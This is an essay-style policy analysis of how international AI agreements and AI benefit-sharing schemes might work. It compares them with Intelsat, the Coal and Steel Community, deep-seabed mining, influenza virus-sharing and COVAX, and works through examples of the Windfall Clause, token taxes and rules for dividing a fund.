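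The Community probably helped keep the peace mainly by making Germany's recovery acceptable to France. In terms of the bargaining theory of war, France was a state whose rival was growing stronger. American forces protected it from the worst outcome, while the High Authority gave it some influence over the industries that had made Germany dangerous. West Germany accepted the High Authority's limits because France accepted the same ones. A joint AI project could offer a similar exchange among allies, but it is hard to imagine China accepting American protection as part of the deal.

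### Intelsat

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's project, pooled satellites and the money to build them. A 1962 US law led to the creation of Comsat, a private company that was to work with other countries to establish a global commercial satellite system "as expeditiously as practicable" (COMSAT, 1978). Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Each paid part of the cost and received a matching share of the revenue.

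The United States dominated at first. Comsat managed the system and held 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed votes totaling at least 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's share, so the United States could block any proposal but needed some support to pass one. Its allies accepted this because they wanted the service and depended on American rockets, but they insisted that the arrangement be temporary.

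Intelsat's permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and tied each member's investment and votes to its use of the satellites. No country could have more than 40% of the votes on the board, and all members had an equal voice in a separate assembly, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (2016). As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the 1980s. Intelsat could easily check each member's use because the traffic passed through its own satellites.

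Intelsat charged the same price on busy and quiet routes, which benefited poorer countries. Suppose 90 circuits on busy routes cost $1 each to provide and 10 on quiet routes cost $5 each. A uniform price of $1.40 covers the total. Users of quiet routes, many of them in poorer countries, then pay 72% less than their circuits cost to provide, while users of busy routes pay 40% more. Intelsat also leased spare capacity to countries such as Algeria for their domestic networks, and in the 1980s it offered free satellite time for health and education projects.

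This kind of sharing is hard to maintain once competitors appear. In the example, a rival could charge $1.10 on the busy routes and make a profit, leaving Intelsat with the expensive ones. The United States decided in 1984 to allow private competitors, and undersea fibre-optic cables soon took much of the busiest traffic. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, but a small intergovernmental organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving countries that depended on it.

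Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat does show this for friendly countries, but the Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 helped found a rival network, Intersputnik. Sharing satellites also carried less risk than sharing AGI would. Members could wait nine years for a fairer voting system because a lead in telephone satellites did not let the United States overpower them, but such a wait might be far too long if AGI gave its owner a decisive military advantage.

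### Which conditions hold for AI

The successful cases had a leader that nobody expected to be overtaken soon, members that were already allies or had just fought a war to a clear end, and physical items that could be counted. The table compares these cases with two possible AI agreements.

| Agreement | Secure leader | Earlier alliance or defeat | Observable materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No, the American monopoly was temporary | A wartime alliance that was breaking up | Large plants, but uranium proved too common |
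| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, two superpowers | Alliances on both sides | Mostly, though Iraq hid its programme |
| Coal and Steel Community | Yes, the United States as protector | Both | Yes |
| Intelsat | Yes, the United States | Alliance among most founders | Yes |
| AI project among US allies | Yes in chips, less clearly in models | Alliance | New chips, but not algorithms |
| AI regime including China | Yes in chips, less clearly in models | Neither | New chips, but not algorithms |

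The American lead in AI is less secure than its atomic monopoly was in 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, while the best open Chinese model is about three months behind the best closed models. A country that expects to catch up has a reason to delay any agreement that would lock in its current position. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons bring little advantage once a country can reliably retaliate, but that AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. The leading AI powers may therefore find it harder to feel that they have enough.

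The United States and China have no shared victory or alliance to build on, but Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the superpowers did in 1946. Governments would also have to pool a technology that private companies own. The Coal and Steel Community shows that they could do this by regulating the companies jointly, without buying them.

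Chips are the closest AI equivalent to uranium or steel, though counting them does not detect improvements in algorithms. The earlier materials lost importance or became easier to find, and chip controls could similarly weaken if China built a competitive industry. Members would do better to set up lasting institutions while the supply of chips is still concentrated.

The precedents make two kinds of agreement look more realistic than a pool shared by the United States and China. American allies could build AI together, as Intelsat's members built satellites. The United States and China could also cooperate to keep dangerous AI from other countries and terrorists, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Ho and colleagues likewise expect monitoring between major rivals to be very difficult, but think a regime could limit competition among smaller powers. Either agreement could reduce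 some dangers while the main AI race continued.

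## How AI's benefits could be divided

"Benefit sharing" can mean anything from donating computer chips to sending people money, so states that agreed to it would still have to settle what to share, who pays, who receives and on what conditions. Each choice limits the others. For example, a fund can divide money equally among everyone alive, which isn't possible with engineers' time. An openly released model can reach every country, but nobody can attach lasting conditions to it.

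### What to share

Dennis and colleagues, whose lead authors mostly work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describe three ways to share AI's benefits: sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and money. They consider how each would affect economic growth, cooperation between states and self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control.

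The resources for building AI include computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Governments could create a common pool of computing power and grant time on it, much as European states share CERN. Donors could also pay the cloud bills of developers in poorer countries. Those developers would not have to buy hardware, and donors could adjust the amount as needs change. A trust could license a country's recordings and texts to AI companies in return for a share of the companies' revenue.

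Sharing resources does the most for self-determination, because local developers can build what foreign companies neglect. But growth may take longer, since one resource is of little use without the others. Chips, for example, need engineers, who often leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also warns that spreading computing capacity to many states could make it harder for them to coordinate on responsible use. If the chips come from leading developers, the transfer may delay discoveries that would eventually have helped the recipients too.

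Sharing access means letting people use systems that others have built. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do for other products. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. A price of $2 would have cut that to about 2%, though some customers in rich countries would have disguised their location to get the lower price. Governments could subsidise access instead. The US Export-Import Bank does this through loans, but it authorised less than $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

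Access probably brings growth soonest, because recipients do not have to develop anything from scratch. It does least for self-determination, since the supplier still controls the system unless it releases the weights. It is the most convenient of the three for cooperation, because a supplier can offer access in return for good behaviour. But Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would achieve much. An organisation that offered it would also have to pay for education and infrastructure and help local companies grow, and they are unsure whether this would promote development effectively.

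Money is the most flexible benefit, because a family that needs a roof more than a chatbot can spend it on a roof. It also gives a country something to lose by racing, without directly improving that country's AI. But money alone gives a country no say in how AI develops, and no existing institution could pay everyone in the world. Dennis and colleagues expect a full system to combine all three approaches. They would begin with internet connections and specialised tools for health, farming and public services, which carry little risk.

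### A pledge to give away windfall profits

The largest sums in these plans depend on profits that nobody has earned yet. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign binding contracts while enormous profits are still unlikely. (O'Keefe later designed Chips for Peace.) If a company later made profits that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could explain, it would have to donate a share of them for the good of humanity.

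The share of profits a company owes would rise in bands, like an income tax. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

If world output were $120 trillion, a company with profits equal to 2% of it would earn $2.4 trillion a year. It would owe 1% of the $1.08 trillion in the second band, or $10.8 billion, and 20% of the $1.2 trillion in the third, or $240 billion. The total is about $251 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the company's profit and about $30 for each of the world's 8.3 billion people.

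| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Owed under the Windfall Clause | Amount per person | Profit attributable to a 1% shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | $0 | $0 | $1 billion |
| $600 billion | 0.5% | $4.8 billion | $0.58 | $6 billion |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | $30 | $24 billion |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.17 trillion | $262 | $120 billion |

The clause raises large sums only if a single company becomes extraordinarily profitable. Four rivals that each earned 0.5% of world output would also make $2.4 trillion between them, but they would owe only $19 billion. A company could try to lower its payment by splitting itself into four, so the contract would have to count linked companies as one. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that published the original report, presented the clause as a response to an unlikely event rather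 than a tax on ordinary success.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that company directors can promise such a gift despite their legal duty to act in the company's interest, because American courts judge a gift by its expected cost when the company promises it. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After allowing for the long wait and the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost of the promise at $649 million, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They compare the pledge to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion, but they were reasonable pay when he received them.

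This defence weakens as success becomes more likely. If the chance were 10% instead of 1%, the same promise would cost about $6.5 billion, and shareholders would have better grounds to object. Companies can therefore sign most easily while success still looks unlikely, which is also when the public has the least reason to ask them to.

Even a signed pledge might not produce the money. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, notes that companies can move profits elsewhere, hide them or reinvest them to stay below a threshold. Ordinary taxes have the same weakness, but governments have more power to investigate. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but they prefer to start with the clause because it needs the consent of a few companies instead of a majority of voters, and because the money could cross borders more easily than tax revenue usually does.

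The pledge also needs an organisation to distribute the money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, began developing the Windfall Trust for this purpose and was turning it into a separate non-profit in late 2024. The trust's goal is a minimum income for everyone in the world, starting with the most economically vulnerable people.

Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the trust, draws lessons from funds that already pay dividends. Alaska typically sends each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year from its oil wealth, but the state can cut the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians protects its members' casino dividends under tribal law and holds children's shares in trust until they are adults. A global fund would need protection as strong as the tribe's, but would have to secure it without a global legislature or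 court.

### Public shares in AI companies

A fund that owned shares would benefit before a company's profits reached windfall levels. A 1% shareholding earns more than the Windfall Clause would until the company's profit reaches about $1.2 trillion a year (see the last column of the table). Yelizarova also thinks companies would find it harder to evade their obligations to a shareholder than a pledge, because a shareholder has a legal claim on the company's future value. But the fund would have to acquire the shares early, and nobody knows whether most of the value will go to AI developers, chipmakers, cloud providers or companies that use AI to replace staff.

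A small shareholding provides little per person when the whole world shares it. One percent of a company worth $1.75 trillion is $17.5 billion, or about $2 a person, which the fund could pay out only once. If the fund kept the shares and they paid a 5% dividend, each person would get about 11 cents a year. At that dividend rate, matching the $30 a year in the Windfall Clause example would take $5 trillion of shares.

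The American senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a holding of that size for the United States alone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that under his bill the public would own half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% dividend would pay every American $1,000 a year. Divided among everyone in the world, that dividend of $350 billion would come to only $42 each. Making the fund global would therefore mean asking American voters to give up more than $950 a year each.

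The campaign group Equal Right argues for a global fund in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*. It reasons that AI companies took their training data from many countries and that people in many countries may lose work to AI. The fund would draw on several sources of revenue and make unconditional payments to everyone.

Governments could also buy shares on the open market. Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral "AI Growth Bond", in which a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would grow with the industry, so it would work like insurance, paying the most if AI companies took over much of the economy. But the fund would pay the market price, so the companies would give nothing away. It would gain only if AI earned more than other investors already expect, and taxpayers would lose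 money if AI earned less. Poorer countries would gain reliably only if richer ones put up the money.

### Taxing AI where people use it

A country without AI companies can tax its residents' use of AI, even though it cannot easily tax the profits of foreign AI companies. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends research into a surcharge on the tokens that AI companies bill to customers. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged $1 for tokens would pay 10 cents to the government of the customer's country. The company would owe the same amount if it ran the model in a tax haven. Small providers would be exempt.

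The companies that rent out computing power would check the token count. If they could not verify it, the tax authority would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would examine the system itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps, so for now only the audits, the most intrusive step, would work. They have no ready solution for companies that run open models on their own machines. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so a uniform tax per token would charge speakers of some languages more. Irwin and colleagues suggest different rates for different languages.

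The tax would raise revenue for each country in proportion to what its residents spend on AI. If residents of a rich country spent $10 billion a year and residents of a poor one spent $50 million, a 10% tax would raise $1 billion in the first and $5 million in the second. It might help Brazil or India substantially but Malawi very little, unless richer countries shared some of their revenue. Customers would probably bear part of the cost through higher prices. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid discouraging investment, but that would leave much of the AI that companies might use in place of workers untaxed.

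The United States could try to block the tax. It threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services, which were supplied mostly by American companies. Irwin and colleagues think countries acting together could resist, and they point to the EU, which passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. The EU may be able to resist, but a group of low-income countries would have much less market power.

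### Why everyone might have a claim

All these plans assume that people who did not build AI should share in what it earns. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend this assumption in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, arguing that everyone is entitled to material benefits from advanced technologies, not just the opportunity to benefit.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept the design secret for more than three generations. In 1959 Volvo let other carmakers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

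Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then offer five arguments and consider the main weakness of each:

- **Human rights.** People have a right to essentials such as health and education, and technology is often the best practical way to provide them. This claim ends once people's basic needs are met.
- **Preventing waste.** People who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. Critics reply that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the cost is small compared with the possible gain.
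- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Some philosophers agree that this is unfair but deny that it creates duties for people who did not cause it.
- **Shared knowledge.** AI depends on centuries of science and on today's schools, laboratories and public data. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people do not owe anything for benefits they merely receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers do more than receive this knowledge, because they use it on an industrial scale to make money.
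- **Unjust institutions.** The rules of the world economy shape people's lives without their consent and often favour rich countries. Those who gain from the rules share a responsibility to put this right.

The arguments allow inventors a larger reward and rule out only an exclusive right to the benefits. Because this conclusion is modest, a reader who rejects two or three of the arguments can still accept it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that in a world like ours everyone is owed "something significant", but they leave open the hardest practical questions of how much that is and how to pay it.

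### Four rules for dividing a fund

The arguments also point to different ways of dividing the money. The arguments from human rights and luck of birth favour the poor, while the argument from shared knowledge gives some support to giving more to people who contributed more. A regime would also have its own reason to reward countries that follow its rules.

Three imagined countries sharing a $10 billion fund show how much the results can differ. The first is rich, makes chips and has 50 million people, none extremely poor. The second is a middle-income country with 100 million people, 10 million of them extremely poor, and an AI industry that it won't let inspectors visit. The third is a poor country with 100 million people, 40 million of them extremely poor, and no AI industry. The three supplied 80%, 18% and 2% of the chips, data and research that went into the AI.

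| Rule | Rich chipmaker | Middle-income developer | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amount per head | $2 billion ($40 each) | $4 billion ($40 each) | $4 billion ($40 each) |
| By need (number of extremely poor people) | $0 | $2 billion ($20 each) | $8 billion ($80 each) |
| By contribution | $8 billion ($160 each) | $1.8 billion ($18 each) | $0.2 billion ($2 each) |
| By compliance, then per head | $3.3 billion ($67 each) | $0 | $6.7 billion ($67 each) |

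Equal shares are the easiest to explain, and they give every voter a reason to defend the fund. But $40 means little in a rich country, and the same money would do much more if it were divided by need. About one person in ten worldwide lives on less than $3 a day. If the $251 billion in the Windfall Clause example went only to them, each would get around $300 a year, more than a quarter of the yearly income of someone living on $3 a day.

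Dividing AI's benefits by contribution would mostly reward countries already doing well out of AI. It would also cause disputes with no way to settle them, because nobody can measure how much a Kenyan data labeller or a nineteenth-century mathematician added to a modern model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this uncertainty is itself a reason to spread the benefits widely.

The poor country can easily meet the compliance rule and earn its share, because it has no AI industry to inspect. The country that matters most for safety will refuse to comply if it values its secrecy more than the $4 billion it would receive. The fund could offer it more, but other countries might then conclude that a dangerous AI programme is a good way to attract money.

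Splitting the fund would limit the harm. If half were distributed by need, without conditions, and half by compliance, the extremely poor people in the middle-income country would still receive $1 billion even if their government refused to admit inspectors. But the government would have less reason to admit them, because refusing would cost it only $2 billion.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries on how AI's gains should be shared. When money is limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need instead of spreading it thinly, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. Asked why the gains should be shared, 46% said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. Two-thirds of respondents were under 35 and all had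 internet access, so the survey is weak evidence of what the people whom a need-based fund would serve first think.

Two-thirds of the participants also wanted a global fund to send cash straight to people, and only 9% wanted it to pay for government grants or services. But when asked about their own community after AI had automated many jobs, 57% preferred free public services and 10% preferred cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but do not trust their governments to provide them. Paying people directly would bypass corrupt officials, but it could not build a power line or a hospital. Governments might also object to outsiders deciding how to distribute large sums inside their borders.

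### Conditions, and what a giver can take back

The conditions attached to sharing AI can serve safety or merely the supplier's interests. A supplier might reasonably ask a country to protect a powerful model from theft. Dennis and colleagues also mention conditions that would keep recipients dependent, such as a ban on developing rival models or a requirement to use only the supplier's cloud. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation could admit only states that have joined a system of AI governance, and exclude those likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes.

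A threat to withdraw a benefit works only if the giver can carry it out, which depends on what it has given.

| What the recipient has | If the recipient breaks the rules | If the giver breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing or online access to a model | The supplier can cut it off at once | The recipient loses it at once |
| Chips | The supplier can stop further deliveries | The recipient keeps its existing chips |
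| Downloaded open model | Nobody can take it back | The recipient keeps it but may get no newer version |
| Regular cash payments | The payer can stop the next one | The recipient keeps past payments |
| Dividends from shares in an independent fund | The trustees can hold them back | The company cannot easily stop them without also stopping other shareholders' dividends |

An independent fund can ease the trade-off between the giver's control and the recipient's security, because trustees, rather than the company, decide whether a recipient has broken the rules. The rules could also require a warning before benefits are cut, and protect support for hospitals and direct payments to poor households during any dispute. If individuals have a claim to benefit, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, it is hard to justify taking away a farmer's payment because a ministry turned inspectors away.

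*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) is an attempt by Oxford researchers to combine access and safety in one design. It defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety", so a plan that spread dangerous AI would not qualify, however generous it was. The framework has three parts: redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

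The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggests that India, which has built widely used public payment systems, could host shared models and multilingual data for partner countries and provide them with computing credits. The paper also suggests that patent pools, which have helped poorer countries obtain medicines, could give developers easier access to important AI techniques, and that licences for open models could include safeguards. It adds that countries could form partnerships around a common need, such as training or electricity, instead of negotiating as North and South.

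Most of these measures would spread technology that is already fairly safe to share, so they do not show how the framework would handle a conflict between its second and third parts. Such a conflict could arise when a country wants a capability that others think is too dangerous to spread. Someone would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to share, and recipients would have good reason to demand a say.

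### Would sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

AI that helps a laboratory design a vaccine might also help someone design a pathogen. Dennis and colleagues warn that the harm from sharing such systems could outweigh all the benefits. Poorer countries might suffer most, because they have fewer resources to deal with an outbreak or a cyberattack.

Sharing technology could also draw more countries into the race. If winning is worth 100 units and racing costs 10, a country with a 5% chance of winning will stay out, because it can expect only 5 units in return. If shared technology raised its chance to 20%, its expected return would rise to 20 units and it would join. To keep it out, the others would have to offer benefits worth more than its net gain of 10 units, on the condition that it would lose them by racing.

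Supporters can answer much of this by sharing specialised tools, as the nuclear record also suggests. For more capable systems, the developer can keep the weights and let people use the model online, with limits on how they can modify it. Cloud companies can check what kind of work their customers are running, so that nobody uses donated computing power to train a dangerous model. Some AI systems, such as those that detect disease outbreaks or defend networks, make the giver safer when others have them. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China, despite their rivalry, because a collision in orbit would harm both.

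Sharing AI's benefits as money is safer than sharing chips, although a government could use the money to buy chips. At $30 per person, a country of 100 million people would receive $3 billion a year, far more than the estimated $78 million cost of the computing used to train GPT-4. Paying households instead of the treasury would greatly reduce this risk.

These answers work better for narrow tools and cash than for the most capable general systems, which a country would most want for self-determination. Closely monitored online access might be safe enough, but it would leave the country dependent on its supplier. A regime that took the danger seriously would probably have to refuse some countries the full independence they want and offer them money and a vote on the rules instead.

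### Would the rich keep their promises?

Promises to share future wealth face the commitment problem, and governments have a poor record of keeping even smaller promises. The UN has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target in 2023. Companies also change their plans. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon this structure to attract more investment.

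The Windfall Clause would make a company's promise to share its AI profits a legal contract, which is harder to drop than a mission statement. But a company that owed $251 billion a year could afford many lawyers and lobbyists to contest it. Its home government could also pass a law releasing the company from the contract, and might want to if the money would otherwise leave the country.

Donors would be more believable if they handed something over before they became rich, because recipients would then have evidence of how they act. They could put shares in an independent fund now, or pay for power lines and training, which are hard to take back. Yelizarova suggests starting with small payments to the poorest communities, partly to build the payment system and public trust before larger sums arrive.

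Ownership has to be secure as well as early. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and did not understand what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became immensely rich. A similar scheme went better in Czechoslovakia, and Yelizarova attributes the difference to a public information campaign and a more stable economy. A global fund could prevent such sales by holding the shares permanently and paying out only the dividends. The government of the country where the companies are based could still tax the dividends heavily or seize the shares, so the fund would need protection from it.

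## Earlier attempts to share a global resource or medicine

Under past promises to share a global resource, poorer countries have usually received less than they expected, and received it later. The rules for sharing the wealth of the deep seabed date from 1982 and have not yet produced any royalties. COVAX, the Covid-19 vaccine scheme, delivered less than half of its target for 2021. A smaller agreement on influenza viruses has worked better, partly because vaccine makers need the virus samples and pay a regular charge for the network that supplies them.

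### The deep seabed

In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national limits "the common heritage of mankind". Its most valuable known deposits are potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to manage mining there and share the proceeds.

The convention set detailed terms before anyone had mined commercially. A company that wanted a site would have to propose two of equal value, and the Authority would reserve one for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company. Members would finance the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and loan guarantees. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent elsewhere.

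Miners could choose to pay the Authority 5% of the value of their metals for ten years and 12% after that. A mine that produced $1 billion of metal a year would have paid $50 million a year at first and $120 million later. If the Authority had divided this equally among its roughly 170 members, each would have received about $300,000 a year at first and $700,000 later.

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified it for it to take effect, but nearly all of them were developing countries without the technology or money to mine. A 1994 agreement brought in most of the richer states by removing the terms they disliked. It ended the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and required the Enterprise to start with joint ventures. It also dropped the 5% and 12% rates. Miners would instead pay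 about as much as they would for mining on land, at rates the Authority would set later.

The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining, and its council delayed them again in July, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The Center campaigns against seabed mining, and more than 40 governments also oppose it for now, mainly because scientists know little about the damage it would do. The lack of royalties therefore results partly from caution about mining, not only from a failure to share.

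The reserved sites survived the 1994 changes, but they have not turned poorer countries into miners. Nauru and Tonga each sponsor a contractor with a reserved site, and both contractors belong to The Metals Company, which was founded in Canada. The two contractors are now suing the Authority. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the suit, which is the first contentious case before the seabed chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal.

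The United States never ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for one within a week. The United States has since begun to license commercial mining in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico, according to *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026).

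Mathlouthi argues that the duty to prevent pollution binds the United States because it is part of customary law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty. But customary law sets no royalty rate, so a company with only an American licence could mine without paying the Authority anything. Similarly, the members of an AI regime might persuade an outsider that it has a duty not to endanger others, but still have no way to collect a share of its profits.

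### Indonesia's virus samples

Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose scientists needed them to track changes in the virus and prepare vaccines. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had supplied (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). Indonesia objected that poorer countries gave away their samples and then could not afford the products companies made from them.

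In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six countries, including Indonesia, make and stockpile vaccines, but this did not end the dispute. That May, WHO members agreed to work on a fairer system, and Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

Indonesia's legal case was questionable. It claimed the viruses as its sovereign property, using principles from a convention on biological diversity. Fidler objected that the convention protects resources countries want to conserve, whereas everyone wanted to get rid of H5N1. American officials also argued that new health rules would oblige countries to share samples without conditions. Withholding samples was dangerous too, including for Indonesians. But it made other governments negotiate about vaccines after years of complaints had failed to.

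The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members adopted in 2011. It shares benefits in two ways. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network together pay about half of its running costs each year. This contribution is currently $28 million, according to WHO's *Influenza* (2024), and most of it goes to countries with weak defences against influenza. Anyone outside the network who receives a sample must also sign a binding contract. Under WHO's *SMTA 2*, the standard version, a vaccine maker picks at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line.

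Companies had paid $350 million by the framework's fifteenth year, and 86 countries had received support, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. That total equals 12.5 years of contributions at the current rate, so companies seem to have paid most of what they owed. It averages at most about $4 million per supported country over the whole period, enough to train laboratory staff but not to build a vaccine factory.

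WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* reports deals with 15 makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs. The deals cover about 11% of future vaccine production and secure about four times as much vaccine as was available in the 2009 influenza pandemic. None of this vaccine has been delivered yet, because there has been no influenza pandemic since then. A government could still stop a factory from exporting the doses, since the contracts bind only the companies.

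The framework's other weakness is that researchers can often work from a virus's genetic sequence instead of a sample. Sequence data fall outside its definition of shared materials, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*, so a company that downloads a sequence does not have to sign the contract that comes with a sample. Samples can also lose their value when researchers can get them elsewhere. In 2016 Brazilian law made it hard for foreign researchers to obtain Zika samples, but negotiations over access became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect their own, as *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* describes.

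A country's bargaining power therefore depends on how long others would have to wait for a substitute. The supplier of an AI model has the same kind of power over countries that rely on it, except that in the case discussed here the supplier is the poorer country.

### COVAX

The WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, launched COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. Donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies, while richer members would pay for their own. COVAX planned to supply countries in proportion to population until each had enough for 20% of its people. After that, countries at greater risk would get more.

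COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses by the end of 2021 but did not pass 1 billion until mid-January 2022. By then most people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with about one in ten in low-income countries.

One reason was that rich countries had ordered first. By mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, and just over half were for high-income countries, which have about 14% of the world's people. COVAX was still raising money then, so it had to wait behind them.

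Suppose factories make 100 million doses a month and rich countries have already ordered the first 600 million. A fund that orders the next 100 million will receive nothing for six months and its whole order in the seventh. If the fund instead had a right to 10% of output, it would receive only 70 million doses by the end of the seventh month, but 10 million of them would arrive in the first. In a pandemic, those early doses could protect nurses and elderly people when they most needed it. This is why the influenza contracts refer to a share of production in real time.

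The other main reason was export restrictions. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India for early supplies. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government largely stopped vaccine exports. By mid-May COVAX had delivered about 65 million doses, when it should have delivered at least 170 million, and Indian deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. US contracts and export rules kept much of the early American production at home, and the European Union required companies to get permission before exporting vaccine.

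Donations from rich countries later filled much of the gap, but often at short notice and with doses about to expire. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because they could not use them in time. Under the population rule, COVAX also sent some vaccine to countries that had plenty. Britain received more than half a million doses despite its own large orders.

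COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi estimates that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer economies. But many of the people it was meant to help got the vaccine only after the most dangerous months had passed.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

In April 2025, as governments were finishing a new pandemic treaty, The Peninsula reported that developing countries did not want to hand over pathogens and then wait for vaccines again. WHO members adopted the treaty, called the Pandemic Agreement, in May. Article 12 would give the WHO rapid access during a pandemic to a target of 20% of each participating manufacturer's production of vaccines, treatments and tests ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable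 prices. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

This would correct much of what went wrong with COVAX. The world produced roughly 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. If every manufacturer had taken part, a 20% share would have been 2.2 billion doses, slightly more than COVAX's target. But the agreement covers only manufacturers that choose to participate. It also offers only weak protection against export bans, since Article 12 requires only that governments carry out the system in a way that will "facilitate" exports.

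None of this is in force. Governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot take effect without it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Nine rounds of talks have ended without a deal. Negotiators reported good progress in the latest round, which finished on 13 November, and plan three more between January and March (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*).

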